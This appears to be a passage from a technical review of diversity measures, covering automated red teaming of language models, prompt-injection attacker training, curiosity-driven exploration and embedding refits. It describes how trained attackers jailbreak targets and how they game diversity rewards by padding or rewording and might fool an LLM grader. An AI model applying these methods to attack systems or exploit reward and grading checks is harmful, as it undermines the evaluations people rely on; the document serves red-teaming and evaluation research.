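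To make the set more varied, the developers have a language model rewrite the questions. "How much paracetamol can I give my son?" becomes a frantic message from a parent at midnight, and another question becomes a formal letter. The cosine similarity between questions falls to 0.6 within each behaviour and 0.4 between behaviours. The developers could instead keep the plain wording and write one question for each of four behaviours, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair.

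| Test set | Behaviours covered | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four plain questions on two behaviours | 2 of 5 | 0.37 | 2.12 |
| The same questions, reworded | 2 of 5 | 0.53 | 2.97 |
| Four plain questions on four behaviours | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 2.93 |

Rewording raises both scores without testing any more behaviours. Both scores are also slightly higher for the reworded set than for the one that tests twice as many behaviours. A developer who chose the set with the greatest spread would not test whether the chatbot refers overdose cases to emergency services.

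The rewordings could still be useful, because a chatbot might ask for the child's weight when the question is calm but not when the parent is frantic. But if consistency across wordings matters, developers can test it deliberately by asking about each behaviour in each style. Five behaviours in three styles would need 15 questions, and any missing combination would be easy to see.

*CoverSynth* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing search systems. Its developers first declare which kinds of user and which information needs a test should serve, then measure how evenly the questions are divided among the kinds of user. If four kinds supply 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the questions, the evenness is 0.68, compared with 1 for an equal split. *CoverSynth* also reports the share of document clusters that no question draws on. These measures show gaps within the declared scope, but not a kind of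 user the developers forgot to list.

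## Rewarding red-team attacks for being different

In automated red teaming, developers train one language model, the attacker, to write inputs that make another model, the target, misbehave. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether each attack succeeded, and training makes successful attacks more likely. Developers often use the attacks to train the target to resist them, so they want the attacks to cover many kinds of failure, including some that the designers of a fixed test set didn't think of.

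### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find an approach that works and keep using it. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) suggests this happens because training reinforces the few successes the attacker finds first, and the attacker gets no extra reward for attacks it hasn't tried before.

Repetition can build up under group relative policy optimization, a common training method. The attacker writes several attacks for the same harmful request, and each attack's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the four successes use the same approach, that approach gets three times as much reinforcement as the one used by the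 fourth, and will probably be more common in the next group.

Tava (2026) measured this loss of variety in three training runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Before and after training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests. After 24 updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request had fallen by 37% to 39%. The first attack succeeded on at most 4% of requests before training and on 58% to 85% afterward.

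Part of the fall in distance comes from the attacks growing longer during training, since longer attacks had closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, distance still fell by 28% to 32%.

The fall in distance is also a poor guide to which strategies survived. Distance fell by about 37% in each of two runs, but the largest family of strategies accounted for 79% of successful attacks at the end of one and only 32% at the end of the other. The family labels are rough, because they came from the same embedding model and no person checked them.

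The narrowing probably starts with the reward. In a follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacks narrowed by about half whether or not the target model was also being trained. At each of the 72 updates in the earlier runs, successful attacks were also closer together than the full set of attacks. But each condition had only one run, and Tava didn't test a different reward.

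Embeddings detected this narrowing better than word overlap did. The average embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.211 to about 0.11, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value. By then, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

### Adding a penalty for similarity

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for resembling earlier attacks:

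reward(x) = success(x) − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ cos(**x**, **xᵢ**)

Here **x** is the embedding of the new attack, **x₁** to **xₙ** are the embeddings of earlier attacks, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Hong and colleagues sum the similarities instead of averaging them, and add a second penalty for sharing word sequences with earlier attacks. They also add a bonus for randomness and, to discourage gibberish, a penalty with strength β for straying from the original language model. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses the same two kinds of similarity penalty.

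Hong and colleagues found that their attacker succeeded at least as often as earlier ones and produced more diverse attacks. However, they measured diversity with word overlap and embedding distance, the same two measures they had rewarded in training. The result shows that training improved those scores, but it doesn't show that a person would see more variety.

Averaging an attack's similarity to all earlier attacks can hide a repeat, because a copy of one earlier attack may be unlike all the others. The same problem can arise with the machine-learning agents that Bhushan and colleagues studied. Using only the highest similarity would avoid it.

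The penalty can help, but its effects are unpredictable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a case in which the penalty made successful attacks more diverse and more effective outside the training domain, with a small loss inside that domain. With some other settings, the penalty made training collapse.

### Optimisation finds the cheapest difference

A small example shows how much training against a distance magnifies its errors. Suppose an untrained attacker produces three kinds of attack on a request. Some repeat an earlier success, a few repeat it with unrelated text added, and most try a new strategy. Both kinds of repeat succeed 80% of the time, and the new strategies succeed 20% of the time. The similarity to earlier successes is 1 for a plain repeat, 0.5 for a padded one, and 0.65 for a new strategy, because it still concerns the same request.

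With λ = 0.5, the padded repeat earns the most, 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. In theory, the attacker that best balances this reward against the penalty for straying from the original model produces each attack with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward/β)

The table shows the result for β = 0.05, keeping the similarities fixed for simplicity.

| Kind of attack | Reward with penalty | Share before training | Trained for success only | Trained with penalty |
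|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | 0.30 | 20% | 95% | 12% |
| Repeat with unrelated text | 0.55 | 1% | 5% | 88% |
| New strategy | −0.13 | 79% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Overrating the novelty of padded attacks barely affects measurements of the untrained attacker's output, because only one attack in 100 is padded. After training with the penalty, most attacks are padded. The average distance from earlier successes rises from 0.28 before training to 0.44, even though the new strategies have almost disappeared. A larger λ wouldn't bring them back, because a padded repeat is both more likely to succeed than a new strategy and farther from the earlier attacks in the embedding.

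Real attackers behave similarly. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, found that their attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised length. Chen and colleagues saw the same shortcut in their mathematics experiments.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) also reports that attackers tend to exploit diversity rewards. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that paper's attacker kept the same strategy but changed its wording and capitalization or put irrelevant text in front.

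### Separating the strategy from the request

Embeddings of attacks mostly reflect what the attacker is asking for. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on 50 harmful requests, using two lists of strategies and two embedding models. With one pairing of list and model, attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. Across all four pairings, changing the request had 2.3 to 5.4 times as much effect as changing the strategy.

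An attacker that is free to choose its requests can seem varied just by changing the subject. Song and colleagues measured a diversity score of 0.305 for one existing attacker across a whole set of requests. The score fell to 0.004 after they removed information about the request from the embeddings.

Beutel and colleagues had already tried a similar correction. They find the directions in the embedding space that the attack goals occupy and subtract each attack embedding's component along them, treating the remainder as the attack's style. The attacker makes several attempts in a row, and the reward for each one after the first is a nearest-neighbour novelty score that compares its style with those of the earlier attempts.

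They multiply this by the success and length terms, so an attack that fails can't make up for it by being different. The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts at each goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied embeddings.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, not trained further | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
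| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Trained with the reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Several attempts, overall diversity rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style diversity rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each of the last two attackers did better on the kind of diversity it was rewarded for. The reward from Hong and colleagues quadrupled both diversity scores compared with training for success alone, but Beutel and colleagues describe the resulting attacks as "fairly uniform to the human eye". This is their impression from reading examples, not the result of a rating study. The attacker's success rate with that reward also varied widely between runs.

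Assigning varied goals didn't ensure that the attackers pursued those goals. The success rates in the table count any response that a general moderation filter flagged, but the last two attackers obtained their assigned content only 3% of the time. A long list of goals is therefore weak evidence of coverage unless someone checks which goals the attacks achieved.

Removing the goal stops an attacker from earning the reward by changing the subject, but the style score is still an embedding distance. A new tone or layout could raise that score without changing how the attack works.

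### Rewarding strategies that earlier attacks don't explain

*PIPETTE* compares explanations of how attacks work instead of the attacks themselves. It deals with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in outside material, such as a web page, that an AI agent reads while doing a task for its user. The method has three steps:

1. A language model explains how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
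2. An algorithm embeds these explanations and finds a small set of recurring components, called a strategy dictionary. Each explanation can combine several components.
3. For a new attack, the algorithm picks the most relevant components, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. Rescaling this to run from 0 to 1 gives the Explainability Score.

The attacker's strategy reward is 1 minus the Explainability Score if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails. A successful attack rated 5 gets no reward because known strategies fully explain it, while one rated 2 gets 0.75. He et al. regularly add poorly explained strategies to the dictionary, so the attacker can't keep getting the reward by repeating one discovery.

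They also used the score to test two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer (from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and PISmith. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes as training went on, and measured how well the dictionaries explained a separate collection of attacks. The scores should keep rising as long as an attacker keeps finding relevant strategies, but RL-Hammer's levelled off early, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two rounds.

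The researchers then trained target models on each attacker's successes and tested them with three other attack methods. The table gives results for two targets, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, after reinforcement learning. The last column shows the success rate of the most effective of the three methods.

| Source of training attacks | Training tasks on which an attack succeeded | Explainability of unseen attacks | Highest success rate after training |
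|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% and 25.2% | about 0.20 and 0.35 | 27.5% and 25.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% and 27.3% | no lasting rise | 47.5% and 27.5% |
| *PIPETTE* | 70.5% and 41.1% | about 0.60 and 0.77 | 20.0% and 10.0% |

PISmith succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, but its attacks were worse training material. With a different training method, PISmith's attacks were better training material than RL-Hammer's for Qwen3-4B but worse for Llama. Training on *PIPETTE*'s attacks produced the most resistant model in all four comparisons.

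These results suggest that rewording a few strategies can satisfy a diversity term without improving coverage. They don't isolate the effect of embedding distance, because PISmith's diversity term rewards random word choice instead. *PIPETTE* also supplied more training attacks than the others. Each test used only 40 tasks, so 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 successes.

The Explainability Score has its own weakness, since nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human labels. An attacker might learn to make a familiar strategy look unfamiliar to the grader. The trained models' resistance is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the grader being right.

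### Named risks and strategies

Developers can also list the ways attacks can differ. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that word counts and embedding similarity may miss meaningful variation between attacks. Their grid has 14 risk categories, such as privacy and defamation, on one axis and attack styles, such as role play and slang, on the other. They train several specialised attackers and reward them for producing attacks that fit particular cells.

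The grid matches the questions auditors ask. For example, an auditor can check the privacy row to see whether anyone tested for privacy violations, but couldn't learn this from a Vendi Score of 12. Rewording an attack fills another cell only if the new wording changes the attack's style or causes the classifier to mislabel it. Wang and colleagues report 27.6% better coverage than earlier methods, but they measured it on the same grid they trained their attackers to fill.

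Song and colleagues provide a more independent test. They reward an attack for using strategies that are rare in the attack's group, and for its embedding distance, measured after removing the request. An attack must pass an effectiveness threshold to earn these rewards. They then counted strategies using a separate list of 397. With equal numbers of successful attacks, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many listed strategies as the strongest alternative.

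Both rewards increased diversity in a smaller experiment. The diversity score was 0.259 with both, 0.235 without the reward for named strategies and 0.177 without the distance rewards. Because this score is an embedding distance, it may understate what the named strategies added. Removing the effectiveness threshold raised diversity to 0.321 but lowered the success rate on the first attempt from 66.7% to 41.3%.

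A fixed list of attack types misses any type that isn't on it, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Labelling attacks from the list may even hide the omission. In Tava's first study, software gave each successful attack the closest of seven strategy labels, or "other" if its cosine similarity to all seven was below 0.25. This is a low threshold, and no attack was labelled "other". Either the seven labels covered every strategy, or the software gave some unfamiliar strategies familiar labels.

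The four main approaches therefore fail in different ways:

| Approach | What makes an attack different | A reworded repeat | A strategy nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Few shared word sequences and a distant embedding | Can earn the reward | Earns it if the text is different enough |
| Beutel and colleagues | A distant embedding after removing the goal | Can earn the reward | Earns it if the style is different enough |
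| Wang and colleagues | Another risk category or attack style | Fills no new cell if labelled correctly | Has no cell of its own |
| He and colleagues | A strategy that earlier attacks don't explain | Earns little if the grader recognises it | Can earn the reward if the language model describes it well |

Auditors can use a list of named attack categories to report what they tested, and a learned measure to look for attacks the list leaves out. When they use the measure to find an attack that fits no category well, a person can decide whether to add a new category.

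### What a coverage claim should state

A reader can check little about the claim that "the attacks were highly diverse." An auditor could instead report that an attacker made 20 attempts at each of the 140 combinations of 14 risk categories and ten styles, and succeeded in 90 combinations. The reader could then see which risks the auditor considered and where the attacker failed.

The 50 cells without a successful attack may still be unsafe. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. When making the claim, the auditor should report the number of attempts in each cell, separate cells where every attack failed from cells that nobody tried, identify the version of the model tested, and explain how they judged success.

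Readers also need to know who or what assigned the attacks to cells, and how often people agreed with the labels. If a classifier mistakes a change of tone for a change of strategy, a reworded attack can fill a second cell. Comparisons between attackers should use equal numbers of successful attacks, as Song and colleagues did, because a larger collection usually contains more strategies.

Finally, the auditor should test the list of styles against attacks from another source, such as human red-teamers. If 15 of 100 such attacks fit none of the ten styles, the grid misses a substantial share of known attacks, even if every cell is full.

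## Curiosity-driven exploration and open-ended search

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards from its environment. When those rewards are rare, an agent acting at random may never reach one. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between some rewards. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching novel or surprising states.

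In an environment with few states, the agent can count its visits to each one. A common bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails when the states are images, because almost no image appears twice, so nearly every state would get the full bonus. The agent needs to treat similar images as the same state, and it usually does this with a network that turns images into embeddings, which this field calls features. If the features exaggerate a difference, training will steer the agent towards states that differ in that way, much as a diversity reward steers red-team attackers towards rewording.

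### Two kinds of intrinsic reward

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward an agent for reaching states that it predicts badly. Their method has three parts:

1. One network turns the images before and after an action into embeddings, and learns to guess the action from them.
2. A second network predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action.
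3. The intrinsic reward is (η/2)‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖², where η sets its size.

The first part determines what the agent is curious about. Leaves moving in a breeze are hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch them forever. But the leaves reveal nothing about what the agent did, so the network has no reason to represent them. With this reward alone, an agent got through a significant portion of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

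In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for finding new images without having it predict the future. A network with fixed random weights embeds each image, and a second network learns to reproduce those embeddings for the images the agent has seen. The reward is the second network's error, which is usually small for images like those already seen, so it works as a rough substitute for a visit count.

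Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits by training the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the first level's 24 rooms. The best agent using random network distillation often found 22.

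Similarity between states still affects the reward in this method, even though it doesn't compute a distance between them. A state gets little reward if the second network can generalise to it from earlier ones. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes how the reward disappears over time as that network generalises. An agent could then enter an unvisited room and get almost no reward, which would be missed novelty.

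Later methods have changed both kinds of reward. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses a single prediction objective both to train the embedding and to reward the agent. It did better than both earlier methods on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target embeddings from a normal distribution instead of fixing one per image, to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse. Its theory treats the distributions for different states as independent, although a neural network may give similar states similar distributions.

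### The noisy television

The standard example of a failure of curiosity-driven exploration is a television showing random static. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may stay in front of the screen and learn nothing, because it can never predict the next frame.

The size of this false reward depends on the embedding. Suppose a television switches at random between two pictures whose embeddings are a distance d apart. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, which is wrong by d/2 every time, so the squared error stays at d²/4 however long the agent watches. If d is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step (ignoring the factor η/2). A new corridor might give a reward of 3 on the first visit, but that reward shrinks as the agent learns to predict the corridor. The television's reward falls to zero only if the embedding gives both pictures the same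 vector.

Pathak and colleagues' embedding should do this when the pictures have nothing to do with the agent's actions. It offers less protection if the agent controls the television. When pressing a button brings up a random channel, the network can infer the press from the change of picture, so training encourages it to represent the pictures. The agent still can't predict which channel will come next, so every press earns a curiosity reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, demonstrated this weakness of prediction-based curiosity in a 3D maze containing a television that the agent controlled.

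Random network distillation handles the remote control better. The fixed network always gives a channel the same embedding, so the reward for each channel fades once the agent has seen it often enough, whatever order the channels come in. With static, every frame is a new image, so the reward fades only if the second network can generalise from the frames it was trained on to the next one.

The table summarises what the design of each method implies for an agent that has watched for a long time.

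| What the television shows | Error in predicting pixels | Error in predicting action-related features | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static that the agent can't affect | Keeps paying | Stops paying if the features omit the static | Stops paying if the second network generalises across frames |
| Two pictures alternating at random | Keeps paying | Stops paying if the features omit the pictures | Stops paying |
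| A random channel at each press of a button | Keeps paying | Can keep paying | Stops paying once every channel is familiar |

### Which differences the features should keep

According to the large-scale study, features should be compact, leaving out irrelevant detail, and sufficient, keeping everything that matters. They should also be stable, because an agent learns poorly when the reward for the same state keeps changing. Features produce false novelty when they aren't compact and missed novelty when they aren't sufficient.

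No option in the study was clearly sufficient, stable and compact. Raw pixels are sufficient and stable but not compact. The features of a fixed random network are stable but may lose important information. Features trained to identify the agent's actions are compact, but they change during training and may omit things the agent can't immediately affect.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate them. Curiosity based on pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents with action-related features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The action-related features also seemed to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Random features may have done well because Atari images are simple. A good score doesn't always mean good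 exploration, since some games happen to reward what a curious agent does.

In a 3D environment, an agent that walks around a chair sees many different images of one object. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, tested whether language could group such images into more useful states. They used Never Give Up, which stores the embedding of every state the agent visits in an episode and rewards the agent for reaching states whose embeddings are far from their nearest stored neighbours. Changing the embedding therefore changes what counts as new, even though the formula for this nearest-neighbour novelty score stays the same.

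The standard version uses visual features related to the agent's actions. Tam and colleagues replaced these with embeddings of captions that the simulator generated, or with image embeddings from models trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP. The agent chose its actions based on the images and its instructions, such as "Lift a cup". The captions and new embeddings were used only to calculate its reward.

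In a simulated city, with no reward except novelty, agents using caption embeddings covered up to three times as much ground as the standard version, and those using image embeddings covered about twice as much. In a simulated house, both kinds of embedding made learning 50% to 70% more efficient when the agent had to lift an object or put it somewhere. The gain was 18% to 38% when it had to find a toy in a cluttered house with several rooms.

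Captions help exploration a little by dividing the world into fewer states, but harder tasks also require dividing scenes by meaning. To separate these effects, Tam and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching scenes whose captions a network predicted badly. For a second agent, they reassigned the captions so that scenes with similar random visual features shared one, while each caption stayed about as common as before. The second agent learned to lift objects faster than one using ordinary random network distillation, but failed at the two harder tasks.

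Within the same house, embeddings from an ImageNet classifier, which learns to name one object per picture, helped the agent with lifting and placing but made it worse at finding the toy.

These environments favoured language because they imitated everyday places, and the tasks in the house involved objects with ordinary names. A caption such as "a TV with no signal" usefully leaves out the static, but "a key near a lock" also leaves out the angle of the key. CLIP often misses orientation too, so an agent that has to turn a key might get no reward for finding the right position.

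### Novelty search and its endless variations

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which searches without a goal. It keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and favours new ones that lie far from them. A researcher first has to choose a descriptor, the list of numbers that represents a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, a descriptor that records only where the robot stops treats two very different routes to one spot as the same behaviour, while one that records the whole path counts every wobble as a difference.

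Open-ended search tries to produce new tasks, skills or designs indefinitely. In a large enough space, a system can always find something it has not done before, such as arranging the cutlery slightly differently. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that any fixed formula for novelty or interest can be exploited this way, and they use a language model to judge interest instead.

*OMNI* first estimates learning progress, which is how quickly the agent's success at a task is changing. It compares a recent average of the success rate with a slower-moving one:

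LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. Tasks that the agent has mastered, or can't do at all, score close to 0.

Choosing tasks by learning progress doesn't filter out trivial variations. As an agent gets better at collecting wood, its success at collecting two or three pieces changes too, so each of these tasks gets its own training time. *OMNI* therefore gives a language model a list of tasks that the agent does well and asks which of the remaining tasks would be interesting to learn. *OMNI* then multiplies the weight of any task the model labels boring by 0.001. If five interesting tasks and 45 boring variations all show equal learning progress, this raises the interesting tasks' share of training from 10% to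 99%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They added 90 repetitive tasks to Crafter, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invents the tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks learned in ten runs. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

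| Environment | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | *OMNI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter experiment is weak evidence that the model shares human interests. Zhang and colleagues decided in advance that repetitions were boring, and they labeled repetitions of mastered tasks as uninteresting in the prompt's examples. But the agent also learned more tasks overall, and that gain doesn't depend on how the researchers classified them. In the kitchen experiment, the other two methods drew tasks at random, and most were too hard, so much of *OMNI*'s advantage may come from GPT-4 suggesting achievable tasks.

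Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a judge based on embedding distance. It grouped task descriptions by their sentence embeddings and treated a task as boring if its group already contained an interesting one. This worked as well as the language model when the only boring tasks were repetitions, since "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" have similar embeddings.

The embedding judge did significantly worse when Zhang and colleagues added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". They suggest that it overrates a task like "collect wood and stone" because the description is longer, and underrates "collect coal" because the description resembles "collect wood". For an agent that can already collect wood and stone, the first task would be false novelty and the second would be missed novelty.

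### Where embeddings remain in *OMNI-EPIC*

In *OMNI*, the tasks have to fit an existing environment. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, have a language model write the environments as well, in a physics simulator. The system repeats five steps:

1. Pick a task at random from an archive of earlier successes and failures, and retrieve the tasks most similar to it.
2. Show these to a language model and ask for a new task that is interesting and learnable.
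3. Have a language model write the code for the environment and the reward.
4. Retrieve the archived tasks closest to the new one, and ask a language model whether the new task is interestingly different from them.
5. Train an agent on the task if the answer is yes, and add the result to the archive.

Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks because the whole archive may not fit in the model's input, so embeddings still determine which earlier tasks the judge receives. If the archive contains "push a crate onto a button to open a gate" and the new task is "hold a door open using a heavy object", the judge can recognise the repetition only if the search retrieves the earlier task.

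In a 200-iteration run that trained no agents, the system went from three simple starting tasks to tasks involving moving platforms, ball games and clearing up a building site. It also produced close variations, including several tasks that required a robot to fetch something and bring it back outdoors, through connected rooms or between two levels, with time limits of three or five minutes. Faldor and colleagues consider these variations interesting, but a person might not find all of them so.

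They compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that had no judgments of interest. The full system produced significantly more diverse tasks, but they measured diversity with an embedding too. They converted each task to a text embedding, reduced it to two dimensions and counted how many squares of a grid the tasks filled. Each version had only three runs. If each run counts as one observation, the exact form of their significance test can't give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference.

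A second measure counted tasks that agents had solved and that a language model judged interesting. The full system again scored highest, over five runs. This measure favours the full system because a model had already filtered its tasks by a similar standard. Nobody asked people whether the tasks were interesting or new, but a study with 50 participants checked the software that decides whether an agent has succeeded, and its results matched their judgments 72.7% of the time.

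### Whether human interest is the right target

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that *OMNI*'s approach works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. A language model trained on human writing predicts what a person would want to learn next, but an artificial agent has different knowledge and learns differently, so it may benefit from something else. Human intuition may also be a poor guide in fields people have not yet explored.

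An experiment in *OMNI* supports this objection. Zhang and colleagues added tasks with synonymous names to Crafter, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". GPT-3 classified the synonyms as boring, as most people would. But the agent received each task as a set of words with no information about their meanings, so it had to learn separately what "gather" required. Agents trained with *OMNI* learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone.

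When the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent didn't understand synonyms, GPT-3 changed its judgments and the agent learned 393 tasks. With an ideal judge that the researchers had built by hand, the agent learned 389. A human-like judge can therefore allow for an agent's needs if someone describes them. In early tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also revised their judgments when given data showing that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms. Someone still has to supply the right information, which is harder when an agent's limitations are less obvious.

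Zhang and colleagues also expect that training a system to satisfy the judge would eventually expose the judge's errors, and they propose updating the judge with human feedback. That could filter out tasks that people find pointless, but it might not help with distinctions that matter only to the agent.

### Rewarding progress instead of difference

Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that an agent should seek what it can learn from, a criterion that requires no human standard. *OMNI*'s learning progress is one version of this idea. Another is compression progress, which measures how much an observation helps a system shorten its description of all its data. The description's length is the number of bits needed for the model plus the bits needed for whatever the model leaves unexplained.

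Suppose a system sees 1,000 binary digits, and a rule for alternating 0s and 1s takes 20 bits to write down:

| Digits | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, rule already known | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating, rule not yet known | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Random static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Prediction error would keep rewarding the static. Compression progress doesn't reward the static, and it stops rewarding the alternating digits once the system has learned the rule. Visit counts work less well than compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that an agent seeking uncommon states ends up visiting every state equally often and stops learning. If there are too many states to visit, the result depends entirely on which states the agent's model groups together.

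The difficulty is that a system can measure its progress only after doing the learning, and it can't afford to train on everything just to find out what was worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They imagine a search through increasingly complex models of the data. Let t be the complexity that the search has reached, in bits, and m the complexity at which it last found a shorter description. Under two common assumptions about which data are likely, they prove that

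probability of further progress ≈ 2^−(t − m)

apart from smaller terms. Searching through another ten bits without success therefore divides the chance of a breakthrough by about 1,000. The size of earlier breakthroughs makes almost no difference in this theory, whereas many practical methods favour tasks with the largest recent improvement. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, the theory predicts almost no further progress at all.

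The proof involves running times that no real computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three very simple programming systems, about 2.5 billion programs in total. The longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. These programs are much simpler than a neural network exploring a house, and the experiments didn't train an agent to seek compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the rule to be too pessimistic for subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to raise new questions.

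Compression progress also doesn't measure whether what the agent learns is useful to anyone. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list the Mandelbrot set, a fractal with endless fine detail, among the objects that seem to offer a nearly inexhaustible supply of patterns. An agent that sought only compression progress might study it indefinitely, even if its developers had built it to tidy kitchens.

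## Refitting or replacing the distance

*OMNI* avoids some of the errors of embedding distance by using a language model's judgment instead. Researchers can also correct the distance by collecting human similarity judgments and adjusting the embedding to match them.

### A linear map fitted to human choices

The simplest correction leaves the model alone and changes its output. It multiplies every embedding **x** by a matrix W and adds a constant vector **b**, giving W**x** + **b**. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, chose W and **b** using 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about the 1,854 object photographs in THINGS. If Sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the adjusted vectors for pictures i and j, the probability that a and b are the most similar pair among i, j and k is

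p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

The loss is the average of −log p(a, b) over all the answers, where a and b are the two pictures the person did not pick. A penalty, λ‖W‖², keeps the entries of W small.

Suppose an embedding has one entry for colour and one for kind of thing. A lettuce is at (1, 0.5), a tomato at (−1, 0.5) and a green frog at (1, −0.5). The dot product is −0.75 for lettuce and tomato, 0.75 for lettuce and frog, and −1.25 for tomato and frog. If a person picks the frog as the odd one out, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.16, and the loss is 1.81. If W halves the colour entry and doubles the kind entry, the first two dot products swap values. The probability rises to 0.74 and the loss falls to 0.31. With the lettuce as the only precedent, the frog's novelty score rises from 0.4 to 1.6, and the tomato's falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

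Fitting W to the human answers alone can ruin the embedding for other uses. The triplets contain randomly chosen objects, which usually belong to different broad categories, so the answers contain little information about fine distinctions and the fitted map can lose them. In one CLIP model, only 12.2% of ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour after this refit. A nearest-neighbour novelty score would then compare most pictures with a different precedent.

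Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss and called the result the gLocal transform. One term keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave all cosine similarities unchanged. The other penalises changes in each picture's similarities to its close neighbours. With both terms, 76.3% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour. The table shows results for a CLIP model trained on two billion captioned images.

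| Test | Original embedding | Fitted to human answers only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS | 47.50% | 60.47% | 60.38% |
| Classification from five examples per class | 71.10% | 50.71% | 72.27% |
| Anomaly detection | 94.79% | 93.09% | 96.65% |

The two refits agree with people almost equally well, so the odd-one-out score can't reveal that one of them has damaged the embedding.

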